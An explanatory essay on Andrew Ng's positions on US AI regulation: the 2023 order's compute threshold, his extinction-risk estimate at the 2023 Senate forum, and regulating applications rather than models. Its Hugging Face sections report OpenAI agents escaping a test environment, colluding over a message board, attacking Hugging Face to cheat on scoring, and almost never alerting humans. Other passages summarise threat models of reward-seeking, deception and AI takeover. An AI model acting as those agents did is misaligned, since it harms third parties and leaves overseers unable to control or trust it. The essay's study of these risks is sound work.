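# Andrew Ng on US federal AI policy and the 2023 executive order

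## The 2023 executive order and Ng's case against its compute threshold

Andrew Ng is a computer scientist who teaches at Stanford University and co-founded Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research team, and the online-course company Coursera. His education company, DeepLearning.AI, publishes The Batch, a weekly newsletter on AI. In 2023, he became one of the best-known technical critics of American plans to regulate AI. He made much of his case in response to Executive Order 14110 ("the 2023 order"), which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Ng supports some rules on AI, but he objected to rules that apply to a model because of the amount of computation used to train it, before anyone has put it to use.

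A few technical terms carry the dispute. A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model that developers can adapt to many tasks, and the most capable foundation models at a given time are frontier models. Inside a model are its parameters, or weights: billions of numbers that training adjusts, bit by bit, as the model processes text in fragments called tokens. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others release them for anyone to download and run, a practice known as open weights, though Ng usually says "open source". Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training, and for ordinary language models a rule of thumb gives it:

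training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is approximately the number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model reads the token, and working out how to adjust that parameter afterwards takes about four more operations.

### What the order required

Most of the order instructed federal agencies, but one part put duties on private companies. *The AI Executive Order*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that this part covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Developers had to keep the government informed about their training of these models and how they protected it from intruders, who held the weights and how they guarded them, and how the models had performed in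 red-team tests, which are structured attempts to find flaws. Until the government issued its own testing guidance, companies had to report any red-teaming they had done on specified dangers, including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication. Arnold & Porter's *Expansive Reporting Requirements on AI Technologies* (2023) stressed that the duty covered planned as well as current training, and that the Commerce Department had 90 days to impose it.

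Owners of large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre. All these thresholds were provisional, since the order told the Commerce Department to set its own definitions and keep updating them. The reporting provisions did not require companies to seek permission to train or release a model.

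A model with a trillion parameters would reach the order's threshold of 10^26 operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens of text. Training GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, took 3.14 × 10^23 operations, so the threshold was 318 times that amount. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about a fifth of the threshold. Someone who attended a briefing on the order told Time magazine that a Biden administration official had said the White House set the number to exclude existing models, but that the next generation of leading models would probably cross it.

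A cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second would need about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, by Morrison Foerster's calculation. At its theoretical maximum, it would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days. But the chip count assumes Nvidia's headline speed, and real training runs get perhaps a fifth of that, so two months is more realistic. That comes to about 70 million chip-hours, or about $140 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, a cost that matters for Ng's argument about small companies.

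An executive order can bind private firms only where the Constitution or Congress has given the president the power. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 Korean War statute that lets presidents steer industry for national defense, which the act defines broadly enough to include emergency preparedness and critical infrastructure. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts the act's powers into priority orders, production incentives and various other tools. The order's reporting duties were based on one of those other tools, a power to collect information from industry. Critics thought this stretched the act too far. At a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives, a member asked what testing results had to do with defense production and said that "we are not at war today". The order ended before any court settled the question.

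### Ng's objections

In a post on 31 October, the day after the signing, Ng (2023) agreed that the country needs laws to make AI applications safe, fair and transparent, but he objected to the order's use of the Defense Production Act. Invoking a law meant for war and emergencies, he wrote, "distorts AI through the lens of security". According to Data Science Central's paraphrase of the post, AI has both civilian and military uses, as electricity and encryption do, and it is a mistake to treat the safety of the civilian uses as a military question. Some of the security language was probably legally necessary, because without new legislation Biden needed a defense rationale to compel any reports. But this does not answer Ng's worry, since agencies that collect information under a defense statute may well read it as defense information.

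Ng also objected to the order's focus on foundation models. The Batch's report on the order, *White House Moves to Regulate AI*, closed with an editorial comment that called them "the wrong focus". According to the comment, reporting duties and standards for these models slow down basic technology, whereas underwriting tools, healthcare devices and autonomous vehicles carry known risks that a regulator can address. The comment also said there was "much good" in the order but did not list the good parts, though the report described privacy measures, action against discriminatory algorithms and a public pool of computing power for researchers. In his own post, Ng granted that the order was not yet stifling startups or open source, and said he hoped the White House would arrive at good regulation.

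Ng feared that as computing got cheaper, small companies without a compliance department would run into a threshold that only giants could reach in 2023. "Today's supercomputer is tomorrow's pocket watch", he wrote, adding that governments' reporting requirements tend to grow more burdensome with time. Others who knew the field saw the same possibility. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* found no released model above 10^26 operations and expected little short-term effect, but said the threshold might not look high in five or ten years, by which time the legal framework would be in place. A legal commentary on JD Supra based its argument on prices, saying that computing power per dollar grows tenfold every few years.

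Ng's deeper objection was that compute is the wrong thing to measure. *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, from that December, compares AI models to electric motors. A 100-horsepower motor suits an electric car, and a 2-horsepower motor suits a powerful blender. Ng conceded that the bigger motor can do more damage. But either can go into a dangerous medical device, a bioweapons lab or an armed drone, so the law regulates devices, biological products and weapons rather than motors. Similarly, a small model can give bad medical advice or control a weapon as readily as a large one.

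Jim Fan, a researcher at Nvidia who endorsed Ng's post, gave the example of a robot dog carrying a gun and running an ethnicity classifier and a small image-recognition model with under 100 million parameters. It would be a killing machine, yet need only a tiny fraction of a language model's compute. Fan's example shows that low compute doesn't prove a system is safe. But the order never assumed that it did, and most of its sections dealt with particular uses and harms regardless of model size.

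The motor comparison is weaker for large models. A 100-horsepower motor does the same thing as a 2-horsepower motor with more power, and its buyer knows in advance what it will do. Larger language models have repeatedly shown new kinds of abilities that smaller ones lacked, and their developers have often discovered these after training. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, welcomed the threshold for this reason, arguing that nobody can write use-by-use rules for abilities that nobody has predicted. Mowshowitz (2023), in *Reactions to the Executive Order*, collected Hammond's post along with Ng's and dozens of others.

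### The case for counting operations

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats a compute threshold as a first filter for models that might be risky. Defenders of thresholds do not claim that compute measures danger. When a model exceeds the threshold, its developer notifies the government, and the model then undergoes evaluations and risk assessments. Only those results should guide the choice of precautions. The paper also recommends that regulators update the threshold as technology changes and supplement it with other measures.

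Compute is a practical measure for the threshold because a developer can calculate it with almost no effort from the planned parameters and tokens before training starts, when no one can yet test the model's abilities or count its users. Because compute is expensive, the threshold also tends to pick out companies that can afford to file a report. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argued this last point by asking critics to name any part of the report that would be hard to produce for a firm already paying for such a training run. He thought that if the system were obviously harmless, a few lines giving the operation count, the data centre and the standard tests would be enough. Hammond called the threshold "the light-touch approach".

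Not everyone who cared about open source shared Ng's alarm. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose work Ng cites approvingly in his Senate statement, noted that the 10^26 threshold was well above any open project to date and that the order contained no licensing requirement. They thought the order was, on balance, good news for openness. Some people wanted a much lower threshold. One commenter on Mowshowitz's *On the Executive Order* called it "unreasonably high", given that the order only required telling someone about a training run and its safety measures.

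Mowshowitz conceded more to Ng on the growth of regulation. He described slippery-slope arguments as usually valid and agreed that a reporting requirement could become burdensome. But he disagreed with Ng about the threshold itself, writing that the government might one day have to consider lowering it because better algorithms would produce more intelligence from each operation.

### Too many developers, or too few models?

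No official count of models above 10^26 operations exists, because the federal reporting system never came fully into force. The closest available figure is from the Commerce Department, which estimated when it proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024 that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, including owners of clusters as well as developers of models. In early 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, used between 4 and 5 × 10^26 operations. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, and between 103 and 306 would exceed 10^25.

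Forecasts of this sort depend on outsiders' guesses about how much compute companies use, and in December 2026 Anthropic revealed that the guesses about its own models had been too high. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, so this information is first-hand, but it covers only one developer. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, an Anthropic employee confirmed that the figure includes the later stages of training. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov guessed that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, still exceeded 10^26 operations, that Opus 5.5 probably did too, and that several earlier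 Opus models did not.

Three years after the order, the known and suspected crossings of the threshold are by some of the richest developers in the industry. Small companies have not crossed it because of the cost. Even if computing had become ten times cheaper in that time, a generous reading of JD Supra's "every few years", the $140 million run would still cost $14 million, before salaries and failed experiments. Ng gave no date for his prediction, so it may still come true, but nothing so far suggests that a threshold of 10^26 would have covered startups.

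Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, or 216-fold over three years. At that rate, a capability that would have needed 10^26 operations in 2023 would need about 5 × 10^23 in 2026, not much more than GPT-3 took. The extrapolation is rough, since gains at one scale need not carry over to another. An older estimate from CNAS, a Washington think tank, was slower. It had the cost of reaching a given capability falling a thousandfold in five years, roughly fourfold a year, with cheaper hardware included. At either rate, models well below a fixed threshold would, within a few years, have the capabilities it was meant to catch.

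Changes in how companies train models widened the gap. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that when the EU drafted its AI Act, the initial stage of learning from text made up 90 to 99% of training compute, and using more of it reliably produced a stronger model. Developers have since come to rely on distillation (training one model on another's outputs), synthetic data and further training in reasoning. Some of this work uses a lot of compute that the usual count leaves out. A shortage of machines does not explain the low totals either, since Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity in one data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024.

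The rule barely operated, but as far as one can judge, its threshold failed by missing capable models. Ng was right that compute is a poor measure of risk, but in his pocket-watch argument he conflates two trends with opposite effects. Cheaper computing brings more developers over a fixed threshold, while better algorithms let developers reach the same abilities without crossing it. Algorithms have moved faster since 2023, so Mowshowitz's forecast was better than Ng's on this point.

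Yet his remedy would revive Ng's complaint. If regulators had lowered the threshold to 5 × 10^23 to keep pace with capability, a training run of that size would cost well under a million dollars on the same assumptions, and many small firms and university groups would have to file reports. No single threshold can both keep pace with capability and exempt small developers for long. This is a better argument against compute thresholds than Ng's, and it means their defenders need a second criterion.

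The leading laboratories have begun looking for other measures. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model predicts text, and hold back at each limit until they can understand and monitor their systems well enough. Kaplan disclosed Anthropic's figures while responding to that proposal. He praises loss as a research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it, and points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

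### What became of the order

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required companies to report every quarter and kept the 10^26 threshold for models, but it was never finalized. President Donald Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Ng had predicted that the requirements would accumulate over time, but the revocation ended them at the federal level within 15 months of the order.

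Compute thresholds remained in use after the 2023 order ended. In its last days, the Biden administration had used 10^26 operations again in the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export controls that the Trump administration dropped in May 2025. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, known as SB 53, uses the 10^26 threshold to define a frontier model but applies its heavier duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The revenue test largely addresses Ng's objection about small companies. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as states that now require transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers. These duties go beyond the 2023 order because companies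 must publish some of the material. Ng expected requirements to grow, and they have done so more in the states than in Washington.

Companies covered by SB 53 do not have to report every incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. SB 53 was meant for companies like OpenAI, but Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, found that the state did not consider the incident serious enough to require a report under the law.

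In carrying out SB 53, California also still has to decide which companies the law should cover, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). Kaplan's disclosure makes that decision more pressing, because a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model under the Californian definition, however capable it is. The law directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, starting in 2027.

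## The Senate forum of December 2023 and Ng's estimate of extinction risk

Ng took his objections to the Senate's eighth AI Insight Forum on 6 December 2023, five weeks after Biden signed the order. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held nine of these closed-door meetings with people from industry, universities and advocacy groups. He hosted them with Martin Heinrich, a fellow Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The eighth was titled "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.

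In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), Schumer gave the forum's first hour to long-term risks and the second to solutions. He also asked for new metaphors for AI, because he considered it more dangerous than electricity but, in most applications, less dangerous than nuclear power. Ng had already compared AI to electricity and electric motors in his written statement.

According to the U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, the participants included Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, OpenAI's head of preparedness Aleksander Madry, and the venture capitalist Martin Casado. The prominent AI academics Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also took part, as did Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. Ng attended as managing general partner of AI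 Fund, which builds and invests in AI startups.

The meeting was private, so the public record is mainly the written statements and some remarks to reporters. In the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*, attendees described a clear divide between people who took the existential threat seriously and people who doubted that such powerful AI was near. Young told reporters that there were many gradations between doomsday and no doomsday. He said he wanted a method for measuring them, and Ng had brought one to the meeting.

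### One in ten million

Ng complained that most arguments that AI could cause human extinction amounted to "it could happen", which nobody can refute. He wrote that he could not prove AI won't kill everyone, just as he could not prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to find us and wipe us out. He also cited the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on how vivid images make people overestimate the chance of a disaster. He proposed using a Fermi estimate instead, a rough calculation that involves listing the steps required for a catastrophe, estimating the probability of each and multiplying the probabilities.

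For an AI takeover that ends in human extinction within 100 years, Ng listed three steps.

| Step | Ng's estimate | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| A leading AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity | 0.1% | Today's systems already know that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm |
| Other leading systems fail to identify it and raise the alarm or stop it | 1% | Companies, universities and society are getting better at identifying AI risks |
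| The rogue system gains the ability to kill everyone | 1% | Nuclear weapons and similar tools have safeguards |

Multiplying the three gives 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10 million. Ng noted that at that rate, this cause would lead to human extinction once in a billion years on average.

Ng described the calculation as hypothetical and meant to illustrate the method. He acknowledged "debatable assumptions", such as that the rogue AI would be one of the top systems, but said he believed the risk was vanishingly small regardless of the particular figures.

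The estimate depends heavily on the probability assigned to each step. Putting 10% at each step gives one in 1,000, which is 10,000 times higher than Ng's figure. With a world population of eight billion, that raises the expected deaths over the century from 800 to eight million. An expected 800 deaths would hardly justify a new regulation, while eight million would justify a great many. Ng supported each number with a sentence or two, and it is hard to find a reason in them to prefer 1% to 10%.

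His reason for the first number also concerned the AI of 2023, though the estimate covered a century. Soon after the forum he tested that reasoning on GPT-4, as Thubron recounts in *Google Brain co-founder tests AI doomsday threat*. One test involved a function for triggering nuclear war. In another, Ng asked for a way to reduce carbon emissions and added that humans were their biggest cause, and GPT-4 suggested a publicity campaign. The results were fair evidence that a chatbot of the time would not respond to a clumsy request by trying to kill people, but they are little evidence about agents that work for days without supervision, and even less about the systems of 2080.

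### What a single chain leaves out

Multiplying the steps is valid only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened:

P(extinction by this route) = P(rogue) × P(unstopped, given rogue) × P(able to kill everyone, given rogue and unstopped)

The probability of each later step depends on the earlier steps having happened, which is easy to overlook. In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, based on six hurdles with a 50% chance of clearing each. Trump won it, partly because clearing the early hurdles made the later ones easier. Similarly, if a leading AI system has gone rogue, a leading developer's training and testing have failed. Its competitors train their models in much the same way, so theirs may have the same flaw. A rogue system that nobody stops also has more time to acquire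 a weapon.

Even if Ng's figure for one route to extinction is correct, it is only a minimum for the total risk. Ten routes as unlikely as his would add up to only about one in a million, but the total would be much higher if another route were much more likely. Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, described several other possible routes. A person could instruct a powerful system to put its own preservation first, and Bengio pointed out that some AI researchers openly want AI to replace humanity. Organisations could also gradually hand decisions to AI because it is faster and cheaper and their competitors are doing the same, in which case there might be no rogue system to detect.

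Ng did call for similar exercises on other scenarios, but some people mistake his number for the whole risk, as Constantin (2026) did in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*. There is also some chance that the three-step picture is wrong. If that chance is 1%, and the risk in that case is one in 1,000, then the total risk is at least one in 100,000, a hundred times Ng's figure, even if he got every step of his own scenario right.

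### What the other participants asked for

Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, conceded that there is a limit to how confident anyone can be about dangers researchers have not reproduced in a laboratory. But he thought the possible consequences were bad enough to put the burden of proof on developers. He argued that training rewards a model for good behaviour but doesn't let anyone verify which goals the model ends up with. The model might come to treat the reward as its goal, and take control from its operators to secure that reward.

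Bengio therefore asked the Senate to treat a potentially dangerous system as unsafe until its developer proved it safe, as with a new drug. The developer would have to do so before full training and again before deployment. The government could halt development, and the regulator would hold an off-switch because a company might be unwilling to shut down a profitable system. He also proposed publicly funded nonprofit laboratories in several democracies, so that if one powerful AI went rogue, the others could help defend against it. Ng's second step relies on the same kind of defence, but Bengio thought governments would have to build it.

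Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, defined the problem as keeping power, forever, over entities that will eventually be more powerful than we are. He argued that a capable system with a badly specified objective has reason to prevent interference, acquire resources and deceive people, and that language models make the problem worse because they learn by imitating humans and nobody knows which human goals they absorb. Russell also made a point that bears on Ng's third step: an AI system can do enormous damage without a body or built-in weapons, because it can send email, buy things online and hire people.

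He wanted developers to show regulators that their systems were safe before releasing them, as makers of aircraft and medicines do. Because "safe" is too vague for a statute, he suggested starting with red lines, such as self-replication and breaking into other computer systems. Any system that crossed one would have to come off the market immediately.

In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) went further than either of them. He wrote that if developers build smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment, the most likely outcome is human extinction. He noted that people have driven many species extinct without hostility, because human goals conflicted with those species' interests and humans were more intelligent. He argued that developers grow AI systems through training and do not understand how the results work, so they cannot reliably give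 a more intelligent system goals that leave room for humans. Bourgon granted that the AI of 2023 posed no existential threat, and he thought alignment was solvable in principle, perhaps after generations of research.

He asked for a federal office with power to license frontier development and for a registry of advanced chips. Until the office existed, companies would test their models for dangerous capabilities and report to the new AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department, which could stop a project in a national security emergency. He also wanted the United States to lead an international coalition whose members would not build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe.

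Ng and Bourgon differ mainly on what happens by default. Ng assumes that AI stays safe unless several unlikely things go wrong, so he multiplies their probabilities and gets a tiny risk. Bourgon assumes that humans lose control unless they succeed at several hard things, such as solving alignment and persuading every capable country to wait. He gave no numbers, but multiplying probabilities under his assumption can produce a large risk. If survival requires three successes, each with an 80% chance, the risk of failure is about 49%. A Fermi estimate cannot settle which assumption is right, because that takes evidence about how AI systems behave.

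Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, was closer to Ng's view. Her *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* likened fears of "God-like AI" to the old worry that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The comparison understates the uncertainty about AI, because physicists could dismiss the black hole in advance. Cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years, and there is no such track record for superhuman AI. Since senators could not know which experts were right, Omaar still proposed an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would develop tests for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most mental work) and prepare a response plan in case anyone built it.

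Janet Haven, who ran the research institute Data & Society, agreed with Ng in *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (Haven, 2023) that nobody can disprove a hypothetical doomsday. She concluded that Congress should legislate against the harms AI was already causing. She argued that the testing and reporting this required would also help reveal new dangers as they emerged.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

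The best evidence so far on Ng's first two steps comes from the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an account by three outside researchers who spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skill, each meant to work alone. Many tasks were impossible because of faults in the test. Some agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 1,200 ended up using this message board. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack, mostly hoping to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

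Ng gave his first step a probability of only 0.1% because AI systems know that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm. The agents knew much of this. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Cheating on a test is far less serious than wiping out humanity, and METR did not examine whether the agents would have done anything worse. Still, the incident undermines Ng's reason for the 0.1%, because knowing what people want did not make the agents do it.

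It counts even more strongly against his second step, because most of the agents in a position to raise the alarm took part instead. Over 90% of the agents active on the board at the time joined in. Investigators searched about 1,300 records and found only between three and six cases of an agent considering telling a human or reporting the activity outside, and none did. One agent called the activity malicious and stayed out, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher from a hijacked account because it considered this social engineering.

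Ng could reply that these were not really "other" systems. About 95% were copies of a single OpenAI research model, and the rest were copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had reportedly trained its agents to cooperate in some settings. Hugging Face defended itself with help from a different developer's AI, the open-weight model GLM 5.2, according to The Batch. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* explains that Hugging Face turned to Chinese models because it could not use the leading American ones for this. It locked the remaining agents out on 13 July, two days after the attack accelerated.

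The incident therefore supports a narrower version of Ng's second step, in which the monitoring system comes from a different developer and is assigned to monitor. Companies do not always meet both conditions. Even the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the material, because there was too much to read, and they could not rule out that the model had misled them about its fellow agents.

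If the second step rises from 1% to 50% and the others stay the same, Ng's estimate becomes one in 200,000. That is still small, and the incident gives no evidence about his third step, the ability to kill everyone. One of the investigators, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident a "major warning shot" that might be the last, while The Batch called it an "accidental cyberattack".

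### Bioweapons and a warning sign

Thubron reports that in the newsletter describing his GPT-4 experiment, Ng named deliberate misuse of AI as the biggest concern, for instance by a terrorist group or a state seeking a biological weapon. His estimate of one in 10 million does not include the risk from misuse.

He nevertheless told the Senate that such weapons would remain hard to make. He said that ChatGPT will tell anyone how to win an Olympic medal (find a good coach, pick the right sport, train hard), but winning one is still very difficult. Likewise, an AI system might offer suggestions to a would-be attacker, but the attacker would still have to do the laboratory work and complete many other steps. Most of the biologists he had consulted seemed to agree.

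The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and some 30 governments back, was less reassuring. It said that several developers had released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. But it also said that it was hard to tell how much practical obstacles still hold people back. Ng's Olympic argument could therefore still be right, but the evidence does not support much confidence in it.

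Ng also suggested an early warning sign. He argued that before AI lets a poorly funded terrorist design dangerous organisms, it will let rich pharmaceutical companies produce many cures quickly and cheaply. This is sensible, because the best-resourced users usually get the most from a new technology first. But drugs, unlike weapons, must spend years in clinical trials before anyone can call them cures, so a surge of promising early drug candidates would give earlier warning. Neither sign would help if AI made it easier to misuse what biologists already know, because that requires no new discoveries.

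Ng asked Congress to give more money to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, and to the Department of Energy, which has long experience of large-scale computing. He wanted Congress to require them to develop realistic risk scenarios, estimate the odds of each and filter out the fanciful ones. They would work with the health and homeland security departments on biological risks. He stressed that agencies would need enough money to hire AI engineers, who are expensive. Bourgon, who agreed with him on little else, also suggested more funding for NIST.

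This was probably Ng's most useful proposal, but it fits poorly with his opposition to the 2023 order. To estimate the chance that a frontier model goes rogue, a federal team would need to know what happens inside the companies before release, and the order's reports were a way to find out. METR's researchers could study the July attack only because OpenAI gave them access, and OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered.

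### After the forums

Schumer hoped that Senate committees would start writing AI bills in early 2024. In May 2024 the four hosts, as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a roadmap that mentioned "potential doomsday scenarios" alongside risks to the workforce and national security. They called for at least $32 billion a year for civilian AI research and left most of the lawmaking to the committees. That Congress ended in January 2025 without passing a general AI law.

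The debate over extinction risk resumed in September 2026, when a researcher resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that the company was gambling with people's lives. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had long expected developers to make AI safe, now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

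On 17 September, three weeks after METR published its findings, Ng told Bloomberg TV that such warnings were "much more science fiction than science". Constantin, who reported the interview for The Next Web, noted that Ng's wording had barely changed since the Senate forum.

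## Regulating applications rather than models, and the test of 2026

Ng doubted that AI would cause human extinction, but he never opposed all AI regulation. In his Senate statement, he proposed regulating applications of AI rather than the underlying technology. He explained the difference with the example of an electric motor, which has so many uses that a regulator can hardly judge its risks in the abstract. Once someone builds the motor into a blender or an electric car, the regulator can work out what might go wrong and what to require.

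Ng defines a trained model as technology while it stays in a company's data centre, where staff can experiment with it but end-users can't reach it. It becomes an application when engineers use it to build software for a particular purpose, such as medical diagnosis. He wanted rules for applications that would keep medical devices and self-driving cars safe, make lending software treat applicants fairly, and respect free speech on social media without exposing people to foreign disinformation.

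He also wanted stricter duties for applications that are more dangerous or reach more people. A faulty medical device can kill, whereas a chatbot is more likely to misinform. A chatbot with 100 million users creates much more risk than a research project testing on 100. Ng compared this to workplace safety law, which imposes more duties on large employers than on small ones. Reach has an advantage over training compute as a basis for regulation, because a startup pays for compute before it has any customers but can probably afford a compliance department by the time it has 100 million users.

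Ng wanted to require large platforms to be more open about what their products do. He pointed out that the public learned about many of social media's problems through whistleblowers, journalists and luck, and that even YouTube's employees were mostly unaware that its recommendations were amplifying hateful content. He feared that AI companions might be manipulating lonely users in ways nobody would discover. He therefore supported the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would give outside researchers access to social media companies' data, and wanted Congress to extend it to any company that delivers content to a large audience. A company like OpenAI would have found some of these duties more intrusive than the reports required by the 2023 order.

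### Dangers that no list of uses covers

Jérémie Harris, a co-founder of the AI security firm Gladstone AI, made the main objection to Ng's rule in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, available on openparliament.ca. He said that nobody can count all the uses of a system like ChatGPT, which might help in a hospital one day and in space exploration the next, so a regulator who writes rules for each use is playing "this losing game of whac-a-mole". Harris thought this mattered most for extreme risks, such as those from models that are highly aware of their own situation, because these risks come from the model itself and the law has to address them there. For other risks he wanted rules on applications, and he called the two approaches "deeply complementary".

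The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did harm before anyone had turned them into an application. They were still in a security test, and Carrier Management (2026) reported that they were running without the usual safety guardrails. Most were copies of a research model, which Ng's definition counts as technology. Ng could answer that electricity also has countless uses, and that society regulates it well enough by dealing with the dangerous ones. But a motor, unlike these agents, does nothing until someone installs it in a machine.

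Ng might say that a security test is a use of the model, and therefore an application. His rule would then cover the incident, but it would also cover every serious experiment on a model, so the government would be regulating what developers do with models before release. The alternative is to rely on general laws against hacking, which apply after the damage is done.

### A bug-finding model under both approaches

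A model that finds vulnerabilities, the flaws in software that let attackers in, is a good test of the two approaches because attackers and defenders want the same skill from it. If a developer sells access to such a model but keeps the weights on its own servers, the bug-finding service is an application with an identifiable provider. A regulator following Ng's rule could require the provider to check who its customers are, watch for attacks and cut off anyone who misuses the service. A regulator who started with the model would test its hacking ability before launch, and might then impose much the same conditions.

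Anthropic already sorts customers in roughly this way. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October 2026 the company merged two programmes for security professionals into three tiers of access. Of Ng's two criteria, the danger of the application is a better guide than reach to the duties such a service needs, because a few hundred skilled hackers could do more harm with it than 100 million people asking for recipes.

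If the developer releases the weights, anyone can run the model privately, and a user with modest skill can train away its refusals. No provider can then check customers or close accounts. A regulator of applications can still prosecute attackers and require banks and hospitals to protect themselves, but it cannot keep attackers from getting the model. Regulators can do that only before release, while the model is still technology in Ng's sense.

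Acting at that point also has drawbacks. A ban on release would deprive defenders of the model, and Hugging Face relied on an open-weight Chinese model to defend itself in July. An American rule also would not bind Chinese developers. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the research group Neo Research judged DeepSeek v4 Pro, a Chinese model, to be three to six months behind the Western frontier on cybersecurity risk. A pre-release rule in the United States might therefore delay the risk by only a few months, and the value of that delay would depend on how much defenders could fix in that time.

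### Mythos and the June 2026 order

The question became a practical one in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model much better than its predecessors at finding vulnerabilities. The company limited access to selected partners through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software before attackers could use them. Concern about Mythos led President Trump to sign an executive order on 2 June ("the June 2026 order").

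*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the official text of the order, directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Some reports described this as 30 days before public release, which would usually be later. The order also creates a clearinghouse where government and industry can coordinate how they search for flaws and distribute patches.

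| | 2023 order | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training compute above 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold for biological models | Hacking ability above a classified threshold set by the NSA |
| Duty | Report on training, security and red-team results | Offer the government up to 30 days of early access |
| Legal force | Compulsory, under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary; the text disclaims any licensing requirement |
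| Open weights | No restriction, but a government study of risks and benefits | No specific mention, though the disclaimer covers publication and distribution |

The newer trigger would still cover an efficient model with dangerous skills, which a count of operations could miss. But because the threshold is classified, outsiders cannot check it, as any developer could under the 2023 order by calculating whether its model was covered.

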